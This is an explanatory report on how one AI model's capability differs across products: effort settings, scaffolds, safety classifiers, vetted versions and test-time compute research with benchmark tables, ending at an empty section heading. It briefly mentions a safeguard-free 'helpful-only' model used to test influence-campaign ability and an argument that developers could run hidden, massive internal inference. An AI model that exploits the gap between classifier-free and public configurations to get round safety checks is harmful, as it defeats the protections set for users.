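# The gap between what an AI model can do and what its public products offer

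## One model, many configurations

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large set of numbers, which engineers call weights. Training sets the weights, and they don't change until the company trains the model further. Everything else a customer encounters, such as the chat window, the weekly quota and the filter that blocks certain questions, is software and policy around the weights. Two products with the same weights run the same model, but they can still differ a good deal in what they can do.

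Configuration is the usual word for everything around the weights that affects the output. A company may earn a test score with one configuration and sell another. A customer who relies on the score may then expect too much of the product, or a regulator who has tried only the product may underestimate the model.

### From weights to products

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and sells it in several forms. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat, it is called GPT-6 Pro and is included only in the more expensive plans. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan cannot select it there, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, but they can use Astra in Work, which is for longer office tasks, and Codex, which is for programming. These two products have a separate usage allowance. Developers can connect their own software to the model through the programming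 interface, or API, and pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a choice of five effort settings.

Product names don't reliably show which weights are running. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that a subscriber who selects GPT-6 in chat stays on one model, GPT-6 Sol, when moving the slider from Instant up to Extra High. The next setting, Pro, uses Astra. OpenAI describes "Ultra", a choice in Codex, as maximum reasoning plus, for some users, additional agents, though the name suggests a bigger model. People on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, get GPT-5.6 Luna in chat instead of Sol or Astra, so at least part of their shortfall comes from different weights and can't be removed by changing settings.

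Some companies also keep a version for customers they have vetted. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to the public and reserves Claude Mythos for approved organisations. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic's employees may have access to even more capability. At the June 2026 launch of an earlier version, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had worked with the model, and that it could do the job without human help when given protein-design and bioinformatics tools. The company also makes a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical document that accompanies the release, describes using a helpful-only version to test how well the model could run an online influence campaign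 if nothing in its training held it back.

### What can differ

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before and while it answers. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max, which act as a signal rather than a strict budget, so a model at low effort still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. The setting also affects the model's actions. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, a model at higher effort reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a job before it returns to the user. Effort does not make up for weaker weights, though. OpenAI tells its customers that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort.

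The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Text outside it doesn't affect the answer unless the product condenses that text first, as Claude's chat app can do with the early part of a long conversation. The user can't fill the whole window, because system instructions, stored memories and the model's own reasoning take up some of the space, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. The window's size can differ between products that run the same model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in chat and a million in Claude Code.

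A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. On its own, a model can only produce text. A scaffold can use that text to run a program, then return any error message to the model for another try. The scaffold also decides what the model reads. When a user sends a message in Claude Code, the software combines it with tool definitions, project notes, the conversation so far and any open files, and sends everything as one request. The model therefore receives different text when someone types a sentence into Claude Code than when someone types the same sentence into a chat window.

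That bundle includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company or developer places before the user's messages. It can change the model's tone, format and willingness to comply with requests. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the system prompt from the company's own chat site improved how the model handled harmful requests. Developers who use the API write their own system prompt or use none.

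Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens a user may send in a given time. Until the user reaches the cap, the limits don't change any single answer, but they restrict the number of attempts and the length of a job, which matters a lot for work that runs for hours. Past the cap, the user may get a different model. OpenAI, for example, automatically switches subscribers on its $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

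Two kinds of safeguard remain, and they can look alike to users. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding. OpenAI says it uses both for Astra, training the model to respect safety and security boundaries and running automated checks designed to block harmful responses. When a classifier steps in, the user may see a refusal, or the product may hand the request to a weaker model to answer, which is called fallback. Developers using Anthropic's API have some control over which happens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that anyone building on Claude Fable 5 has to plan for declined requests and for retrying them on another Claude model.

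A company can switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for another without changing the model's weights. Refusal training cannot be switched off this way because it alters the weights. A helpful-only model is therefore closely related to the model on sale, but not identical to it. Comparing the two still helps show what is lost to refusals, but the difference in weights adds uncertainty that is absent when comparing one model with and without a classifier.

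### The within-model gap

The within-model gap is the best score anyone is known to have obtained from a set of weights, minus the score of the configuration that a named group of users receives. For a test T and a group G:

gap(G, T) = best known score on T − score on T of the configuration that G receives

Both scores must come from the same weights and the same test. The gap cannot be negative, because if a product beat the record, its score would become the new record. If a classifier or an exhausted quota sends some requests to a weaker model, that model's answers still count towards the group's score, because the users asked for the stronger model.

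An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of group. Suppose one model takes a general programming test and a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, each scored out of 100. The best known configuration uses maximum effort, several agents in parallel and no classifiers. The public products have a classifier that blocks most security requests, and the security test counts a blocked request as a failure.

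| Who receives the configuration | Programming score | Gap | Security score | Gap |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Nobody outside the testing team (best known) | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Vetted security firm, high effort | 74 | 6 | 66 | 4 |
| Ordinary developer, high effort | 74 | 6 | 12 | 58 |
| Chat subscriber, medium effort | 62 | 18 | 10 | 60 |

On programming, the developer scores as well as the vetted firm, and the subscriber scores lower. On security, the developer scores only slightly better than the subscriber. A claim such as "the public gets 90 per cent of the model" is therefore meaningless unless its author specifies which users and which test. Scores within a group also depend on the settings used, because a subscriber who can choose high effort but never moves the slider gets the default. The gap is smaller for the settings people can select than for the ones they mostly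 use, and anyone comparing configurations has to specify which gap they are measuring.

The qualifier "best known" is needed because nobody can try every combination of prompt, tools and effort. The true ceiling may be higher than the best recorded result, so the measured gap is a lower bound. The strongest configuration is also not necessarily the most expensive one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first gave max as the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, but the company corrected it to high two days later.

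Suppose the same company has trained a newer model that scores 90 on the programming test, and only its staff can use it. The ten points between 80 and 90 are a gap between released and unreleased models, which closes when the company releases the newer model. A within-model gap can close in a few hours, without new training, if the company changes a setting or lifts a filter. An employee who runs the newer model at full effort has both advantages, and people discussing what insiders have and outsiders lack tend to conflate the two.

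During training, a company saves copies of the model, called snapshots, each with its own weights. If a snapshot from March beats the one on sale in June, the training in between may be the cause, so nobody can credit the difference to effort or tools. An earlier or later snapshot therefore does not count as the same model, even under the same name. For example, the o3 that OpenAI tried on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024 was not the o3 it later sold. Anthropic states that its evaluations use the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. OpenAI lets API customers lock in a particular version so that performance stays consistent. Chat users have less information about which version they are using. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that in the company edition of ChatGPT, the model behind the label "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive.

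### Price, permission and discovery

A user can lack a capability that the weights contain for three quite different reasons.

Price is the most obvious reason some users don't use a model's strongest configuration. The company offers it, but they decide it isn't worth the money or the wait. For example, subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan can use the Fable models only by buying usage credits on top of the subscription, while the more expensive Max plan includes them up to a limit, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Users are often right to decline the stronger configuration. Anthropic advises customers to keep the max setting of Fable 5.2 for measuring the most the model can do and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter, since it costs more than the level below and often adds little.

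Access also depends on permission, which customers cannot simply buy. OpenAI tells customers who are thinking of topping up, "Credits pay for usage; they do not add model access." Safety classifiers and vetting programmes are limits of this kind. A customer's own organisation can also withhold permission. Astra was off by default at launch in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, so employees could not use it until the workspace owner enabled it. Permission can also depend on the use rather than the person. Any Claude Enterprise customer can run Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs, but putting questions to Mythos 5.1 directly still requires vetting.

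The remaining reason is that nobody has yet found the prompt, tool or scaffold that draws the capability out. Companies are in this position too, and partly admit it in their documentation. Anthropic tells developers to run their own tests at each effort level and not to carry settings over from the previous model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, relayed advice that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that users may get better results by deleting them. The measured gap doesn't include such gains until somebody finds them, and then it grows for everyone else, even though their products have not changed.

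Limits caused by a shortage of computing capacity are hard to classify. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. Subscribers could still buy access with credits, so the obstacle for them was price. If no payment had been enough, the obstacle would have been permission, regardless of Anthropic's motive.

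The word "withheld", which critics of AI companies often use, strictly fits only gaps caused by permission, where the company has something and refuses to provide it. A configuration on the price list is for sale, and a company can't refuse to provide one that nobody has found. In the invented example, the subscriber's 18 missing points on the programming test are a matter of price if the company sells the stronger configuration to anyone who pays. The developer's 58 missing points on the security test are withheld, since the company already makes most of them available to the vetted firm. If a researcher reaches 85 on the programming test next month with a better scaffold, all three customers will be five points further behind, but nobody will have been withholding those points before the discovery.

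## Theory: why extra computation at answer time raises performance

A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Engineers call the computation used for answering "inference compute", to distinguish it from the compute used for training. A company or customer can increase it in two ways without changing the model's weights. The model can reason for longer within one attempt, working through steps and correcting itself before it answers. Or it can attempt the same question many times, and some procedure then picks one of the answers.

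*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared revising an answer with starting afresh on competition maths problems, using Google's PaLM 2 model, which the researchers had trained to revise its own work. With a fixed amount of computation, a single chain of revisions worked best on easy problems. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, probably because revising helps an answer that is nearly right, but a bad approach has to be replaced. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the researchers had to pick the best draft from each chain.

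### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers correctly 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and makes 100 attempts (k = 100), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 99.4%. That chance passes 50% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

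Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that it kept rising across that range for most of the models and tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

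Putting 15.9% and 250 attempts into the formula gives almost exactly 100%, far above the 56% that Brown and colleagues observed. The formula fails here because p differs from problem to problem. If a model averages 5% on a test because it has a 5% chance on every problem, a hundred attempts will solve nearly all of them. If it instead solves a tenth of the problems half the time and the rest never, the average is still 5%, but coverage can't go above 10%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives only an upper bound when applied to an average success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH test 27% of the time. The formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the success rates measured on each problem give 61%, because the model almost never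 solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Repeated attempts can't give a model an ability that its weights lack. Brown and colleagues gave models from the older Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any.

### Picking the right answer

A product usually has to return one answer. If nobody can tell which of the hundred attempts is right, the best anyone can do is choose at random, and the chance of success falls back from 99.4% to 5%.

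A checker can recover some or all of the difference. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of attempts grows, Iyengar shows, the chance of submitting a right answer approaches

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

and goes no higher. The table applies Iyengar's full formula to the same model (p = 0.05, 100 attempts), with a checker that never rejects a right answer.

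| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
| ---: | ---: |
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% |
| All of them | 5% |

A checker that accepts one in twenty wrong answers loses nearly half of the gain, because there are so many wrong answers. Software that verifies formal proofs comes close to the top row. Tests of computer code are less reliable than they look. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. They also ran the tests for 122 of the programming problems on solutions supplied as correct, and for 35 of those problems at least one solution failed. Other AI models can serve as judges, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one maths test fooled at least six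 of eight AI judges, so adding more judges would often repeat the error.

Majority voting returns the model's most common answer across many attempts, so it needs no checker. It can work even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% across dozens of different wrong answers. With enough attempts, the right answer wins the vote. But if 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and extra attempts make this more certain.

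Bay and Yearick measured both effects in a public log of 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 maths problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised that to 45% by about the 64th attempt and then stopped improving, while coverage reached 88%. Voting therefore missed almost half of the problems for which the model had produced a right answer. Brown and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or from a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

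Voting can also lower scores sharply. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking the steps of mathematical solutions. On one set of altered problems, voting cut the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 76.3% to 32.0%, because the model consistently applied a wrong rule.

Better checking improves accuracy more than extra votes do on some tasks. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method for research questions that require a model to search through documents. The method splits each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each part. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while the accuracy of majority voting barely changed. A company with a good checker can therefore get much more accurate answers from the same weights than a customer who can only use majority voting, even if both pay for the same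 number of attempts.

### Each gain costs a multiple of the last

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart showing accuracy in a maths competition rising in a nearly straight line as inference compute increased. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy required exponentially more compute.

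Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score, and a score of 50 costs the seller one cent per question. Then a score of 60 costs ten cents, 70 costs a dollar and 80 costs ten dollars. Going from 50 to 60 adds nine cents per question, while going from 70 to 80 adds nine dollars.

For repeated attempts, the spread in problem difficulty can explain the pattern. If a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in ten attempts, once in a hundred and once in a thousand, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly the same number of additional problems. Researchers have observed the logarithmic curve for longer reasoning in a single attempt, but the formula doesn't imply it there.

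No such line can continue forever, if only because scores stop at 100%. Ord noted that the results from repeated attempts look straight between about 20% and 80% and bend outside that range. Many curves flatten well below 100%. With a perfect checker, the limit is the share of problems the model can ever solve, and with voting, it is the share on which the model's most common answer is right. Longer reasoning has a different limit. Ord explained in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that a model that reasons for ten times as long as before becomes incoherent unless the company has trained it to stay on track. That training changes the weights, so a company can't raise this limit just by changing a setting. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, most of the improvement from ordinary models to the first reasoning models came from making longer reasoning usable.

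Later work supports the general pattern but complicates the details. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) evaluated eight open models on four reasoning tests, generating more than thirty billion tokens. The best achievable score rose with the amount of compute allowed, but no single method of using that compute was best in every case. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) pooled published scores by release date and found diminishing returns in every period. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. The number of tokens that models could use before their scores levelled off generally grew over time, as one would expect if companies were training models to reason for longer. Because this analysis combines results from many different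 models, it is weaker evidence of how extra compute affects a single model than tests that change only that model's effort setting.

Under a flat subscription, the company pays for any extra compute, so it has a reason to limit that compute. It can pass the cost on by adding a more expensive plan, but this may not raise revenue. Ord observed in the interview that a plan at ten times the price brings in less money than the plan below it if it attracts fewer than a tenth of the customers. A company may therefore cap the settings it sells well below the point where extra compute stops improving the model's performance.

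### Trading training for inference

A smaller or less trained model can sometimes match a better one by using more computation at answer time. The extra training compute needed for the same improvement gives a rough measure of how much a higher answer-time setting helps.

The standard early estimate comes from a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Repeated attempts can replace much more training when answers are easy to check. At most, a millionfold increase in inference compute replaces a thousandfold increase in training compute. When answers are hard to check, the limit is about 28 times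 the inference compute in place of ten times the training compute.

Snell and colleagues studied when extra inference is a better use of compute than a larger model. They compared their model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and inference. The smaller model needs less compute for training, which leaves more for its answers, but the extra compute per answer shrinks as the model writes more. By their formula, the smaller model can use about 258 times its usual inference compute if it will write only 0.16 tokens for every token it trained on, but only about 16 times if it will write 22. Extra inference generally worked better on easy and medium problems, or when use was light. Under heavy use, a larger model was often the better choice, and on the hardest problems extra inference helped very little.

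*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters (individual weights) beat one with 405 billion on a standard maths test when given a well-chosen strategy for using the extra computation. The best strategy depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem, so the result is a poor guide to tasks without a good checker.

Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 figures are closer to the old rule of thumb. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Either factor is "somewhat more" than ten.

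Ord gave a slightly different rate, estimating that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, the first and largest stage of training. At the middle of that range, running a model with 100 times more inference compute is like having trained it with about 25 times more. Ord says that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly 100 times more compute. A company that could use 100 times the inference compute of its own product might therefore be most of a model generation ahead of its customers without training a new model. But according to Epoch AI, extra inference can substitute for training only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

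### Ord's argument about internal use

Extra inference for every user multiplies a developer's costs, but extra inference for a single question adds very little. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord calculated that one answer could use trillions of tokens, as many as the model was trained on, before it appreciably increased the developer's total compute. Someone could therefore use, say, 100,000 times as much inference on a few important tasks and get the performance of a new tier of model.

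In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord applied this to the companies themselves. A company might use a million times the normal inference on its own important work, or its government might want to. Outsiders might not learn of it, because many existing rules cover only released models. Measuring the company's computation might not reveal it either, since one job at a millionfold setting uses only as much as a million ordinary users. Ord did not report that any company had done this. The essay also warns of hidden capabilities, but those would come from companies using inference to train better models in private, which would produce new weights.

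The argument requires performance to keep rising at very large multiples of compute, which is plausible for tasks where answers are easy to check. Brown and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a competitive programming system that was still improving at a million attempts per problem. Where voting is the only way to choose an answer, the benefit may run out within a hundred attempts. Ord accepts that plateaus are a real obstacle and wrote that most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at the level of GPT-4. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Multiples in the hundreds are more plausible. In one public example, OpenAI ran o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles with 172 times the compute of a cheaper run.

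The claim about cost is stronger, at least for a few tasks. Ord roughly estimates that an answer takes 1,000 tokens, so a millionfold increase means a billion tokens. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a billion would cost $50,000. If an ordinary answer already takes 20,000 tokens because the model reasons first, the cost would be $1 million. A large AI company can easily afford either amount, but it can't work this way all the time, because with a hundredfold increase in inference per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

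At those prices, outsiders could probably do this too. A bank or a drug company could pay $1 million for an important answer, and a customer with API access can write software to repeat attempts, count votes and run checks. The developer still has some advantages. It pays what the computation costs instead of the list price, has no rate limit unless it sets one for itself, and can let the model reason for longer than the highest setting on sale allows. A customer can make up for the first advantage by paying more, but can't get past the limits on rate and reasoning length unless the developer agrees.

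## Controlled sweeps: one model at different effort settings

Customers can usually make a model reason for longer by raising its effort setting. An effort sweep measures how this affects the model's score, cost and time by running the same tasks at each setting, from low to high. The weights, instructions and tools stay the same, so a reliable difference between two scores comes from the setting.

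### What a sweep isolates

OpenAI and Anthropic use the same names for their five effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. All five run the same weights, but a safety fallback can send some requests to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. These weaker models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, so a difference of a point or so between two settings might not come entirely from Fable.

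Testing every effort setting on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise than the published error margins suggest. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Anthropic gives a standard error of roughly four points for each model. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because on two-thirds of them a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Much of the uncertainty cancels out when the tester subtracts one setting's score from another's, because both scores come from the same tasks.

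Comparing scores from different testers is less reliable. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are difficult even for specialists. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 answered 60.9% of them correctly at max effort without tools, while Artificial Analysis reported 59.1% from its own set-up. That gap of nearly two points is as large as some of the differences between neighbouring effort settings.

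A sweep measures only part of the within-model gap. It normally uses one prompt and one scaffold, so it can't measure what a better prompt or a team of agents would add. It also stops at the highest setting the company sells, and models write very different amounts at that setting. On Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million output tokens at max effort, about five times as many as GPT-6 Astra at its max. Astra's score might rise further if OpenAI added a setting that let it write that much, but a sweep of the existing settings can't test this.

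### Scores at each setting

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The table gives complete sweeps of an Anthropic and an OpenAI model, along with the top scores of three newer models, one of them from Google. A dash means no figure.

| Model | Effort | Score | Points below its best | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
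| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | low | 38 | 12 | $4.47 | – |
| | medium | 43 | 7 | – | – |
| | high | 47 | 3 | – | – |
| | xhigh | 50 | 0 | $10.85 | – |
| | max | 49 | 1 | about $13 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | low | 43 | 14 | $1.42 | 3.1 |
| | medium | 52 | 5 | – | 6.6 |
| | high | 55 | 2 | – | 8.0 |
| | xhigh | 55 | 2 | – | 9.4 |
| | max | 57 | 0 | $6.24 | 19.2 |
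| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | max | 65 | – | $26.54 | 44.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | highest | 62 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | highest | 60 | – | – | – |

The Fable 5.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses version 5.0 of the index. The Astra costs and the Fable 5.2 figures come from version 5.0.1, which has the same nine tests. The $13 is an estimate based on the company's statement that the cost of Fable 5.1 varies up to 2.9-fold between settings. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

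Astra gains nine points from low to medium effort and only five more from medium to max. According to Artificial Analysis, it wrote 10.3 million output tokens at low effort, 18.2 million at medium and 54.3 million at max. It therefore gained about 11 points per doubling of output between low and medium, but only about three per doubling from there to max. This doesn't fit the simple logarithmic pattern, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

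Fable 5.1's score rises more evenly, by five, four and three points, and then falls by one from xhigh to max. Artificial Analysis rounds the scores, so those two settings are nearly tied.

The size of the gap therefore depends mainly on how low the effort setting is. Astra scores five points below its best at medium effort, its default setting, and 14 points below at low effort.

The table gives only a top score for Google's Gemini 4, but earlier figures suggest that Google's models respond similarly to effort. On an older version of the index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 at its higher setting and 65 at low, according to AIGazine. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 73 at xhigh and 67 at medium on the same version, and Claude Opus 4.5 was listed twice, at 70 and 60. But in 2025, GPT-5 scored the same at medium and high effort on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks.

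Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, which changed the scale, so scores from different versions shouldn't be compared. Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on the version in use when Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave it 53, and it scores 49 on version 5.0.

The measured value of effort, and whether max was the best setting, also changed between versions of Artificial Analysis's average of tests. On the version used at launch, Fable 5.1 rose from 58 at low to 66 at max, a range of eight points, and max beat xhigh by one. On version 5.0, the range is 12 points and xhigh beats max by one. Version 5.0 includes a form of FrontierCode, a coding test on which Fable 5.1 does worse at higher effort, which may partly explain the difference.

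### What each setting costs in money and time

The cost of a task rises with effort, but less steeply than the amount of text the model writes. In the launch test of Fable 5.1, output tokens rose 11-fold from low to max, while on the newer index the cost per task rises only 2.9-fold. The two figures come from different sets of tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but the way long jobs are billed helps explain the difference. At each step of a long job, the model takes in its earlier steps and the relevant files again, and the company charges for this input as well as for the output. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model took in 28.3 billion tokens, and its output came to less than 1% of that. Most repeated input is heavily discounted, but there is so much of it that it still adds a good deal to the cost at lower effort.

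The final step up to the highest effort setting is often the worst value. In the launch test, moving Fable 5.1 from xhigh to max raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76, and the score by one point. On the newer index, the same step adds about $2 to the cost and doesn't raise the score.

Whether the top setting is worth its price depends on the job. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, the most of any model on Artificial Analysis's list. Few people would pay that for help with an email, but a firm might pay it for work that would otherwise take an engineer a day.

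Paying for a newer model can be a better use of money than raising the effort on an older one. In November, less than three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, reports that Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher effort. Both improvements came from new weights, so they aren't part of the gap within a single model, but they affect how many customers will want to pay to close it.

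Time can be a tighter limit than money. Astra takes about three minutes per task at low effort and 19 at max. The time rises by only 1.4 minutes from high to xhigh, then doubles at max. The wait before the first word of an answer grows even faster. Artificial Analysis measured it at 3 seconds at low, 6 at medium, 37 at high, 97 at xhigh and 200 at max. A person in conversation will put up with 6 seconds but probably not 200, even for a better answer, while someone who has left the model to work overnight won't notice either delay.

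These times depend on how fast the company serves the model as well as on the model itself. Artificial Analysis earlier measured Astra at 22.2 minutes per task at max effort, when OpenAI's servers were delivering 39 tokens a second instead of 45. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token. At the maximum speed, the 44-minute task would take about 18 minutes and cost around $53.

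### Where extra effort pays

Effort makes the most difference on jobs with many steps, where a model can lose marks by skipping some of them. One example is GDPval-AA, a test of office work in which the model can use the web and run commands on a computer. Testers compare the results and convert them into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1443 at low effort, 1755 at high and 1769 at xhigh. On the usual Elo scale, work done at high effort would beat work done at low effort about 86% of the time, and work done at xhigh would beat work done at high about 52% of the time.

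Programming often follows the same pattern. The Decoder reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Opus 5 at different effort settings on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. The model scored 76.7% at low, 82% at medium and 89.8% at high, then fell to just above 88% at the two highest settings.

On CursorBench, extra effort keeps helping up to higher settings. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built this test from tasks like those its customers bring and measured the results itself. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort, at $3.53 a task, and 73.4% at max, which is about a sixth fewer failures. Even at medium, it did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at max, which scored 67.2% and cost more, at $5.69 a task.

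Some of the loss at low effort comes from the model stopping too soon. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn with a list of remaining steps, or gives up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, and does so more often at low and medium effort. An automatic test marks the unfinished job as a failure, but a user can tell the model to continue, and Anthropic supplies a paragraph for the system prompt that asks it to finish. Low and medium effort may therefore work better for people who supervise the model or use a suitable prompt than they do in automatic tests.

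Extra effort also improves results when the model can check its own work. In one part of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the model receives pictures of an industrial component and writes code that reproduces its shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover, so a perfect copy scores 1. Anthropic found that results improved substantially with effort, especially when Fable 5.1 could run its code and view the resulting shape. The model can then use additional reasoning to compare its draft with the original and correct the differences. Without that feedback, it has to work out what shape its code will produce, and even at max effort Fable 5.1 scored only 0.437, compared with 0.843 with tools.

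Reasoning for longer helps less when something else limits the model, such as how accurately it can see details in an image. Chartography tests precise reading of unusual charts like contour maps and wind roses. Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 42.6% without tools, compared with the 86.2% it scored when it could crop and measure the image. Anthropic concluded that using tools to work on the image can be much more cost-effective than reasoning alone.

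Questions of pure knowledge probably have a similar limit, since a model can't reason its way to an obscure date that it never learned. Few exams test only recall, though. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic plotted Fable 5.1's accuracy at all five effort settings against the average cost per question, both with and without tools. At the max setting, the model scored 65.0% with web search and other tools and 60.9% without them. The cost axis is logarithmic, as in OpenAI's o1 chart, so even where the slope looks steady, the cost of each additional point can rise steeply.

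The highest setting may be most useful for unsolved problems in mathematics and science. Anthropic recommends max effort for such open-ended work and says that gains above high are otherwise uneven. On its internal coding tests, Fable 5.2 scored only slightly higher at xhigh than at high and used many more tokens. The recommendation for open problems is plausible because they offer many approaches to try and a correct solution can be very valuable. However, Anthropic's guide gives no scores by setting for these problems, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

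### Where more effort lowers the score

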